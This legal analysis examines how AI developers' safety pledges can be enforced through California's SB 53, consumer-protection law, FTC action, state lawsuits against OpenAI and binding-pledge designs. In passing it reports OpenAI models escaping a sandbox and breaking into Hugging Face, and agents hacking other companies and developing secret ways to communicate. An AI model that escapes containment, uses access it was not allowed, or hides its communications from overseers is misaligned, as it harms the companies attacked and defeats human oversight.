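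When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can do this in a system card.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are complying with their frameworks. It makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The UCL's ban on deceptive practices has no such exception, so a customer who lost money might do better to rely on the UCL.

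### The penalties

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a prohibited statement or fails to follow its framework, publish a required document, or report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but face no penalty under it.

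The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is not much to these companies. In the earlier example, a developer saved $2 million by skipping a ransomware test. If it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $100,000, so a judge would have to count more than 20 violations before the expected penalty exceeded the savings. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. The attorney general might argue that each day of use is a separate violation, while the developer would say that it skipped one test for one model.

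Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a plaintiff can't get one through a records request.

SB 53 does not require developers to report every serious incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Both points are open to some doubt. The law also covers incidents in which nobody is hurt, if a model deceives its developer to get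 around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

### The employees who can sue

Outsiders will often not know that a developer has broken its framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result, and proposes independent auditors with access to internal records. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators but does not require an audit. AB 1405, as introduced in California in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. That could give a plaintiff better evidence, but not a new right to sue.

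For now, the best source is likely to be someone inside the company. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about what she reasonably believes is a violation of the statute, such as skipping a test that the company's framework requires. The protection doesn't cover a leak to a newspaper. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

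An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. She can ask for an immediate injunction, which stays in force during an appeal, and can recover her legal fees if she wins.

Law firms describe these rights differently. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* calls them a private right of action with fee-shifting. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says relief is limited to injunctions and legal fees, which is probably too narrow. The new whistleblower section mentions only those remedies but preserves remedies under other state laws, so a dismissed employee could add a claim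 for lost wages under California's general whistleblower statute. That statute also protects employees outside the safety team. Neither law lets an employee sue to make the company run the missing test.

### Borrowing SB 53 through the UCL

Customers and injured people have no right to sue under SB 53 itself. In California that often doesn't matter, because the "unlawful" prong of the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another law blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. The lack of a private right of action in that law is not enough to block the claim.

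The court applied this rule in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). Customers accused the bank of breaking a federal law on disclosing account fees. Congress had repealed the right of private persons to sue under that law, but the court let the customers bring a UCL claim because Congress had left room for state laws consistent with the federal one.

California's legislature has expressly forbidden borrowing before. Its 2018 consumer privacy statute states that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 contains no such sentence. Its closing provisions state that its duties are cumulative with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which includes the UCL.

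A developer would rely on the penalty clause, under which a civil penalty can be recovered "only by the Attorney General". It could argue that legislators wanted one public official to decide when a breach justified a lawsuit, and that private suits would upset a compromise the industry had accepted. But "only" refers to the civil penalty, which a private UCL plaintiff can't seek anyway. The plaintiff's reading fits the text better, though a judge who disliked the idea of customers suing over bioweapons tests might favor the developer's argument.

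She would still need to have lost money or property because of the breach, as a company might if it paid investigators after an AI agent broke into its systems.

An injunction would achieve more under SB 53 than in a false-advertising case, where the developer can delete the claim. SB 53 requires the developer to have a framework and follow it, so a judge could order the developer to run a test included in its framework. The developer could avoid the test only by publicly changing the framework and explaining why.

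### Breach as proof of negligence

An injured person can also use SB 53 to argue that a developer was careless. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute and the violation caused death, injury or property damage. The statute must have been designed to prevent that kind of harm and to protect a class of people that includes the victim. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

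In the earlier example, a patient suffered brain damage when criminals used an untested model to attack a hospital. Without SB 53, she can show the jury the developer's framework, but the jurors may decide that a careful company could have skipped the test. The presumption requires the developer to justify skipping it. Unlike a UCL claim, this route doesn't require her to have lost money, and it lets her claim full damages.

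Her main difficulty is showing that SB 53 was meant to prevent her kind of harm. The developer will say that the law is about disasters that kill or injure more than 50 people, and that hers was one injury in a much smaller attack. She could answer that the legislature wanted companies to take precautions before anyone knew how large an attack would be. She could also quote its finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". A judge could accept either argument. The presumption would help the victims much more in an attack that injured several hundred patients.

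The presumption helps a plaintiff prove breach of duty, but it doesn't create a duty of care or a new cause of action, and she must still prove causation. If the judge refuses to apply it, she can still offer the developer's violation of its framework as ordinary evidence of carelessness, since SB 53 preserves existing remedies.

Plaintiffs have started to combine these theories. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a UCL claim, a claim for negligence under the "Cal. Business Code," and a claim for negligent undertaking. The negligence claim could refer to SB 53, which is in California's Business and Professions Code, but its heading does not identify which of the code's thousands of provisions OpenAI allegedly broke.

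California has also considered making injury suits harder to win. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence to some of these suits if a private oversight body had certified the model. The defence might have protected a developer from liability even if the injured person could prove that the developer had skipped a test.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI said in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was its first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

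The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that a "High" rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown that ability in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

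OpenAI accepted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have changed it before the release if the company disagreed with it. In a contract case, a judge might well read an ambiguous sentence against the company that wrote it. But judges are reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, so OpenAI's admission might help it against the attorney general.

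OpenAI's factual argument has a weakness, because the company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Weak tests might not excuse missing safeguards if the framework requires them based on what a model can actually do, but an honest assessment would probably be enough if the requirement depends on OpenAI's own assessment.

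If the clarification only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI needed to do nothing more. But if it changed the meaning, it may have been a material modification, and SB 53 would require OpenAI to publish the modified framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the allegation appears to have followed. In September 2026 the office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. In November the attorney general sued over the Hugging Face attack and accused OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies". The title page of his complaint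 cites the UCL and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, though the state could still try to base a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53.

Almost no private plaintiff could have sued over the Midas Project's allegation. Nobody had reported an injury caused by the missing safeguards, and a customer would have had to show that she paid for the model because she expected it to have them.

The Hugging Face attack led to a similar argument over OpenAI's stricter "Critical" level. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, who both thought the unreleased model involved had probably reached that level. If they were right, OpenAI's framework required safeguards while the model was still in development.

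### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, moved much closer to California's approach after the state's governor negotiated changes. The European Union's AI Act instead imposes its own duty to assess and reduce serious risks, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet it.

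| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | The Act itself, with a framework under the code |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
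| Direct private suit | Whistleblowers only | None | None for damages |

Plaintiffs would find it harder to base a consumer claim on a violation of the state's AI statute in New York than in California. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 stated that it created no private right of action. New York's consumer law also has no equivalent of the "unlawful" prong in California's. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), New York's highest court refused to let buyers of a furniture protection plan use the ban on deceptive practices to enforce a separate statute that gave them no right to sue. A customer would have to show that the developer's statements were themselves deceptive.

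She would have a better chance with a negligence claim. In New York, under *Gilson*, the opera-house case, breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. But once a statute orders the company to follow its rule, she can argue that the company broke the law as well as its own policy. A clause denying a private right of action does not clearly forbid that argument, but a judge might see the argument as an attempt to get around the clause.

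Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. Unless a statute provides otherwise, Illinois courts treat a breach of a law meant to protect life or property as evidence of negligence that the defendant can rebut. They infer a private right to sue under a statute only if it would be practically ineffective without one. Strong public enforcement would therefore make it harder to sue directly under SB 315, but would not necessarily prevent plaintiffs from using a breach as evidence of negligence.

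In Europe, signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show how it does so. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 and must take their commitments under the code into account when setting fines.

European victims may have an indirect route through the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product was defective if the victim shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Courts have not yet decided whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as such requirements. The Act is also on the list of EU laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce in court, although developers could object that only the Commission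 may supervise these models.

### A duty the developer can rewrite

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the statute sets no standard for the justification. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

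Developers have used this freedom. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED. A company that expects to miss a commitment can remove it first, and the attorney general then cannot enforce it.

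Read literally, the timing rule makes this easier by letting a developer loosen its framework on Monday, release a model under the looser version on Tuesday and disclose the change four weeks later. The attorney general could answer that the duty to publish a framework and comply with it applies to the published version. This reading is more sensible because otherwise a company accused of a breach could claim that it had privately changed its framework the day before.

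A developer can also limit its duties by keeping its voluntary commitments in a separate document from the framework the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. An official or a UCL plaintiff could argue that both documents bind the company, since the statute defines a framework broadly as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic would reply that the law requires one framework and that it has identified which document that is.

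Developers have less room to weaken their frameworks under the European approach. A developer that signs the EU's code of practice must send framework updates to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, and if it deletes a safeguard, it still has to satisfy the AI Act. California requires frameworks to cover ten subjects, so a developer can't abolish its framework, but it can replace "outside experts test every model" with "we use outside experts where appropriate". That change would not excuse an earlier release that skipped outside testing, so anyone suing over such a release would benefit from saving a dated copy of the original framework.

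## What can public enforcers do that private plaintiffs cannot?

Public enforcers can sue over a misleading safety pledge without having bought anything or lost money. They can also demand a developer's documents before suing, and some can seek penalties far larger than any customer's loss. In the United States, the main public enforcers are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general. At least ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, but no court appears to have decided yet whether the company misled anyone.

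### The FTC's power over deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business conduct. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and to affect her decision about a product, as the law firm Reed Smith (2026) summarises the test. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Suppose a developer advertises outside testing that never took place. A subscriber who sues has to show that she relied on the claim and paid because of it, while the FTC only has to show that the claim was likely to influence buyers like her.

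Private persons cannot sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers* (1973), consumers sued under it over advertisements for the painkiller Excedrin. A federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress had left enforcement to the FTC. The court reasoned that the agency could choose its cases and develop a consistent policy, and that private suits would interfere with this.

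The FTC's remedies are limited. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties, but a company usually doesn't pay one for a first deception. The FTC normally obtains an order first, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of it. In 2021 the Supreme Court also stopped the FTC from using its quickest route to court to win refunds for consumers, leaving a slower one.

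### False claims to follow a voluntary scheme

Soon after the White House announced AI companies' voluntary commitments in 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* (2023) that the FTC could enforce them. The companies had affirmed the commitments in public, and several had repeated them on their websites. Kelley Drye conceded that many were vague, but thought the FTC could already act on some, such as the promise to test models internally and externally.

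The firm compared the commitments to two schemes for transferring personal data from Europe. From 2000, an American company could receive such data if it voluntarily joined the Safe Harbor programme and certified each year that it followed a set of privacy principles. Before the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply. In January 2014, for example, it settled with twelve companies that had let their certifications lapse but still claimed to be members.

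Google's case was more like a broken safety pledge. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Google had used Gmail users' information to launch a social network, Buzz, contrary to the Safe Harbor principles it claimed to follow. Google settled and accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The following year it paid $22.5 million to settle allegations that it had violated the order, including by falsely claiming to follow a voluntary advertising industry code.

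These cases support Kelley Drye's argument, but most were easier than a case over AI safety would be. Checking whether a football team has renewed its certification is much simpler than checking whether a developer's safeguards are "robust". Companies joining Safe Harbor also knew that the FTC would police the scheme. Kelley Drye admits that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have seldom ruled on the theory's limits.

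### Can an agency enforce an agreement it did not sign?

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, written for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023) argue that it makes little sense for the FTC to enforce a voluntary agreement to which it is not a party, and that Congress never gave the FTC authority over the agreement's subject. They also doubt that the companies signed freely, and ask whether a company that never signed could be liable too.

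Under Section 5, the FTC sues over what a company told consumers, not over breach of an agreement. For example, it cannot make a company manufacture its goods in America, but it can sue one that falsely labels them "Made in USA". A company that never signed or repeated the commitments has not claimed to follow them, so it isn't liable for breaking them. White House pressure is a weak defence, because a false statement misleads customers whatever led the company to make it.

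The hotel group Wyndham made a similar argument about authority when the FTC sued it over weak security after hackers stole its customers' card details. Wyndham argued that Congress had not given the agency power over cybersecurity. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed and held that the FTC could treat careless security as an unfair practice. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. An AI developer might therefore face an unfairness case even if its pledges were too vague for a deception case.

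Furchtgott-Roth and Arner are more persuasive about the wording of the commitments, which had no deadlines or reporting requirements. The FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful qualifications protect a company less than they would in a contract case. But the FTC would still have to identify a false claim that a reasonable person could believe. It does not appear to have brought a case over a broken AI safety pledge.

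### The FTC in 2026

The FTC's main policy proposal on AI in 2026 was its July statement on developers that secretly steer their models, for example towards ideological aims. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law-firm blog, the FTC thinks users expect accurate and objective answers, partly because of how companies market their products and partly because people use AI to get information and solve problems. The statement generally does not cover mistakes caused by the technology's limits. A developer can protect itself by disclosing its aims, but not in the small print of its terms of service.

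This reasoning should help enforce safety pledges. If the FTC can infer a promise of accuracy from a company's marketing, it can surely hold a developer to an express claim that outside experts test every model. But the proposal might cause trouble for cautious developers, because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen is steering its output away from what the user wanted. The developer would probably be safe if it told users clearly that the model refuses such requests, though a disclosure in its safety framework alone might not be prominent enough. The FTC seems to have been concerned with other issues, such as political pressure and Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. It accepted comments until 31 July, and Reed Smith stressed that the statement was not final.

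The FTC is also investigating AI developers. On 30 September it confirmed that it had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The companies had signed the White House Accord one day before the news (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The inquiry covers unfair or deceptive acts, and the FTC could issue formal demands for information (ABC News). The agency has not said whether it has found any violations (Keith 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), and it may never do so. It was already investigating OpenAI in 2023, and that investigation does not appear to have led to a case.

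### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in Highlands County, names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. Four of its ten counts are under Florida's consumer-protection statute, and the rest are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

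Some of these claims concern what OpenAI said about safety. The state alleges that OpenAI misled Floridians by saying that safety is "core to our mission" and that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and that it falsely claimed to test ChatGPT adequately. In support, the state cites the Preparedness Framework, which it says required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by experts and outside auditors. It also alleges, as Adam Raine's parents do, that OpenAI cut the testing of GPT-4o to a week. "Core to our mission" is probably puffery. The statement about teenagers is more definite, since it describes how the product works and is aimed directly at parents.

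In its most specific example of a broken pledge, the state alleges that OpenAI promised safety researchers 20% of its computing power in 2022 but gave them 1 to 2%, mostly on its oldest chips. OpenAI's actual announcement, in July 2023, promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If its computing power later grew tenfold, 20% of the old total would be 2% of the new one, and both figures could be true. The state would need OpenAI's records to show that the company broke the 2023 promise.

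Florida seeks damages, an end to the alleged deception, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Under the statute, a violation is willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive, so the state doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. The complaint does not specify how to count violations. OpenAI has millions of users in Florida, and if a judge counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion.

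OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. For this purpose, a state doesn't count as a citizen of any state, so a company usually can't move a state's suit to federal court just because the company is based elsewhere. Florida also made the case harder to move by suing only under its own law.

### The request to stop new models

On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction while the case is pending. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the injunction would, among other things, bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and from misrepresenting its safety. The request to control new models went well beyond the June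 complaint, which focused on misleading claims, missing warnings and children's data.

Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had practically asked for such an order, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, 2026). This overstates OpenAI's request, because Altman had called for the whole industry to slow down, not for an order against OpenAI alone. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had already paused training its most capable models and wanted policies that apply to "the entire AI industry".

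Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that Uthmeier argued he needed to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, based on his chances of winning. That is an easier test than most private plaintiffs face. The article also notes that under the statute he relied on, an injunction is effective "throughout the state", and it is doubtful whether a Florida judge could use it to control training elsewhere. The motion was still pending in mid-November, the Hindustan Times reported.

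### Eight more states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The claims rest mainly on state consumer-protection laws and public nuisance. Nebraska also cites its law on designing online services for children (The Free Press Journal, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*).

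Like Florida, these states focus on how OpenAI described ChatGPT to families. Several complain that the company presented the chatbot as suitable for children under 13. They also cite the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. In a filing quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Kansas mentions agents hacking into other companies and developing secret ways to communicate.

The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) says they also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Some want it to delete data about minors, and Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) adds that they are seeking the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. The demand about self-improving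 models will be the hardest to justify. A judge who finds that OpenAI misled parents would normally order it to stop doing so and perhaps to change the product, and neither remedy has much to do with self-improvement. The nuisance claim supports the demand better, but the states would have to show that self-improving models endanger their residents.

Pusateri responded for OpenAI in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), saying that no system is perfect, that the company had introduced protections for different age groups, and that it would keep improving them. No judge appears to have ruled on the states' allegations by early December.

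Because the suits are separate, OpenAI has to defend itself under eight different sets of laws. One court may dismiss claims that another allows. A loss in Kansas would not bind a judge in Idaho, but it would pressure OpenAI to settle all the suits.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise its charitable assets. Either could have sued to stop OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. Both agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made written commitments to them, which California recorded in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection.

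The undertakings mostly concern who controls safety decisions. They include the charter's rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and the nonprofit's continued power to appoint and remove those directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to add safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the for-profit board. OpenAI must also give notice of significant changes to its governance.

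These promises are firmer than a public pledge because OpenAI made them to attorneys general who could have blocked a very valuable transaction it wanted. Unlike with the Seoul commitments, it is clear who accepted the promises and that they gave up the chance to oppose the transaction in return. Even if a judge decided that the memorandum was not a contract, the attorneys general could still use their ordinary powers over charities, without having to show reliance or a loss.

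If OpenAI moved the safety committee's powers to the for-profit board, a ChatGPT subscriber could do very little about it, but California's attorney general could demand the relevant records and ask a judge to order OpenAI to restore the committee. OpenAI could not defend itself by publishing a new policy the day before the move, though that defense might work if it were accused of violating its safety framework.

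The undertakings have limits, though. The committee has the power to halt a release but no duty to do so, so OpenAI would not breach the undertakings if the committee approved a dangerous model. A memorandum is also weaker than a court order, because an official has to sue and win before OpenAI risks contempt of court. And the officials had interests besides safety. California, for example, obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state.

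### How public and private suits differ

| | Private plaintiff | State attorney general | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own loss needed | Usually | No | No |
| Evidence before suing | Published documents, leaks, witnesses | Subpoenas | Formal demands |
| Money available | Refunds or damages | Penalties, refunds, sometimes damages | Penalties mainly for breaking an order, refunds by a slower route |
| Bound by a user's arbitration clause | Usually, if a customer | No | No |

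Standing is the clearest difference. The four nonprofits that want to freeze AI development have to argue that they lost money by diverting staff. California's attorney general can sue under the same statute without showing a loss, because Proposition 64 restricted only private plaintiffs, and he can ask for up to $2,500 per violation. He also doesn't have to show the special injury that a private plaintiff needs for a public nuisance claim. Arbitration clauses in customers' contracts don't stop him either, since the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a public agency is not bound by a contract it never signed. Section 230, the First Amendment and federal pre-emption still apply to state suits.

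The power to investigate may matter even more. A private plaintiff can demand test logs only after her case survives a motion to dismiss, whereas California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena before he sued. But an official may not use this power well. Much of Florida's evidence about OpenAI's internal conduct comes from news articles that a private lawyer could also have used, and a large part comes from one *New Yorker* profile of Altman.

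State officials can also act together before anyone sues. In a December 2025 letter, 42 attorneys general told the main developers to improve their testing and safeguards, citing at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Such a letter makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know about the danger. Unlike a private plaintiff, a state can also open a criminal investigation, as Florida has done with OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible.

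Officials can also decide not to sue, or drop a case after an election, while a customer with a good claim can sue regardless of who is in office. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. It cancelled the order in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. In 2023 an anonymous FTC official had told the *Washington Post* that breaking the White House commitments might be deceptive. In 2026 the agency's proposed statement on AI followed an executive order aimed at state AI laws.

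State attorneys general depend less on Washington. Most are elected, and the eight who sued in October came from both parties. Elections give them a reason to choose cases that voters care about, which may be why the states' suits focus on children and suicide. A developer that skipped a promised test for bioweapons risks would attract less attention if nobody was hurt, even though almost no private plaintiff could sue over the omission.

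## How could a pledge be written so that a court would enforce it?

A developer could make a pledge enforceable by signing it with a named organisation, promising a specific action and stating who may sue. Technology companies already make promises of this kind about their patents, and American courts have enforced them for outsiders who had not signed them.

### The patent promises behind Wi-Fi

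A technical standard such as Wi-Fi lets devices from different manufacturers work together. Standards often include patented inventions, and once every manufacturer has adopted a standard, a patent owner could demand an excessive fee. Standards bodies therefore ask owners to promise beforehand to license their patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If an owner refuses, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) keeps the patent out of its standard.

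Motorola made this promise to the ITU about a video standard and to the IEEE, an engineers' association, about Wi-Fi. In October 2010 it offered Microsoft licences for 2.25% of the price of every Xbox or Windows computer, which on a $200 console would be $4.50 for each of the two sets of patents. Microsoft sued for breach of contract in Seattle. Judge James Robart ruled that Motorola's promises were contracts with the standards bodies, and that Microsoft could enforce them as a third-party beneficiary because it used the standards. He calculated a fair rate of about half a cent per unit for the video patents and 3.71 cents for the Wi-Fi patents.

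In 2013 a jury found that Motorola had broken its duty of good faith and awarded Microsoft $14.52 million. Microsoft had moved a distribution centre from Germany to the Netherlands because Motorola had asked a German court to block its sales, and most of the award covered the cost of that move. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in July 2015, in an opinion available on the World Intellectual Property Organization's website.

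Motorola's promise had several things that most AI safety pledges lack. Motorola made it directly to the standards bodies, which gave it a place in the standard in return. It promised a definite act, granting licences. The people the promise was meant to help were easy to identify, and Microsoft could prove what the breach had cost. The weak point was the word "reasonable". Robart heard eighteen witnesses and wrote a 207-page order to decide what it meant. A judge would probably find it even harder to decide whether a developer's safeguards were "adequate", because patent licences at least have market prices to compare.

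People disagree about whether FRAND promises are contracts. In *The FRAND Contract*, Sidak reports that courts applying the laws of Wisconsin, Washington and France have enforced them for outsiders, but one American administrative court declined to. He also cites the law professor Jorge Contreras, who warned in 2015 that the terms might be too indeterminate to enforce.

### Promises to a whole market

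Some companies make patent pledges outside standards bodies. In 2014, for example, Elon Musk announced that Tesla would not sue anyone who used its patents in good faith. In *Patent Pledges*, Contreras (2015) counted more than 150 such pledges. He told Patent Progress (2013) that the market should be able to rely on such promises without lawyers having to twist contract or antitrust law into "doctrinal pretzels".

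*A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* starts from promissory estoppel but presumes that everyone in the market relied on the pledge, an idea borrowed from shareholder fraud suits. The company could rebut this presumption only by showing that the plaintiff had knowingly rejected the pledge. Under this theory, a hospital that built a product on a developer's model would not have to prove that anyone there had read the developer's safety framework.

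Courts do not appear to have adopted Contreras's theory for AI pledges, and it fits them less well than patent pledges. A carmaker that uses Tesla's technology risks a lawsuit if Tesla goes back on its patent pledge, so it is reasonable to presume that the carmaker relied on that pledge. Most chatbot subscribers would have done nothing differently without the developer's safety framework. Contreras would enforce only pledges that are likely to make others rely on them. A developer's assurance to corporate buyers that outside experts test every model could meet that condition, but a pledge made mainly to reassure a government might not.

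He also proposes a public registry, because patent pledges can be hard to find, can disappear, and may not bind a company that later buys the patents. A registry of AI pledges would at least give a plaintiff a dated copy of what the developer promised.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out a binding promise designed for AI companies. A company would agree now to give away part of its profits if AI made it extraordinarily rich. In the paper's example, the company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them.

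The company would sign an agreement with a "distributor", an organisation that would receive and spend the money. If the distributor promised something in return, such as publicising the company's donations, the agreement would be an ordinary contract. If it promised nothing, O'Keefe and colleagues would rely on promissory estoppel and a special rule for charities. Under section 90 of the Restatement, a promise to donate to charity is binding even if nobody relied on it. California and New York still require some reliance, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up the distributor would be enough reliance. The charity rule would not help enforce a promise to test a model, because testing a model is not a gift.

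Other parts of the design would work for a safety pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues want small payments to begin well before any windfall, partly because a company that has already paid will find it harder to claim that it never meant to be bound. A developer could similarly start by submitting its existing models for testing. O'Keefe and colleagues would also extend the clause to subsidiaries so that a company couldn't avoid it by moving its profits. A safety pledge needs the same extension so that a developer can't avoid it by training its next model in an affiliate.

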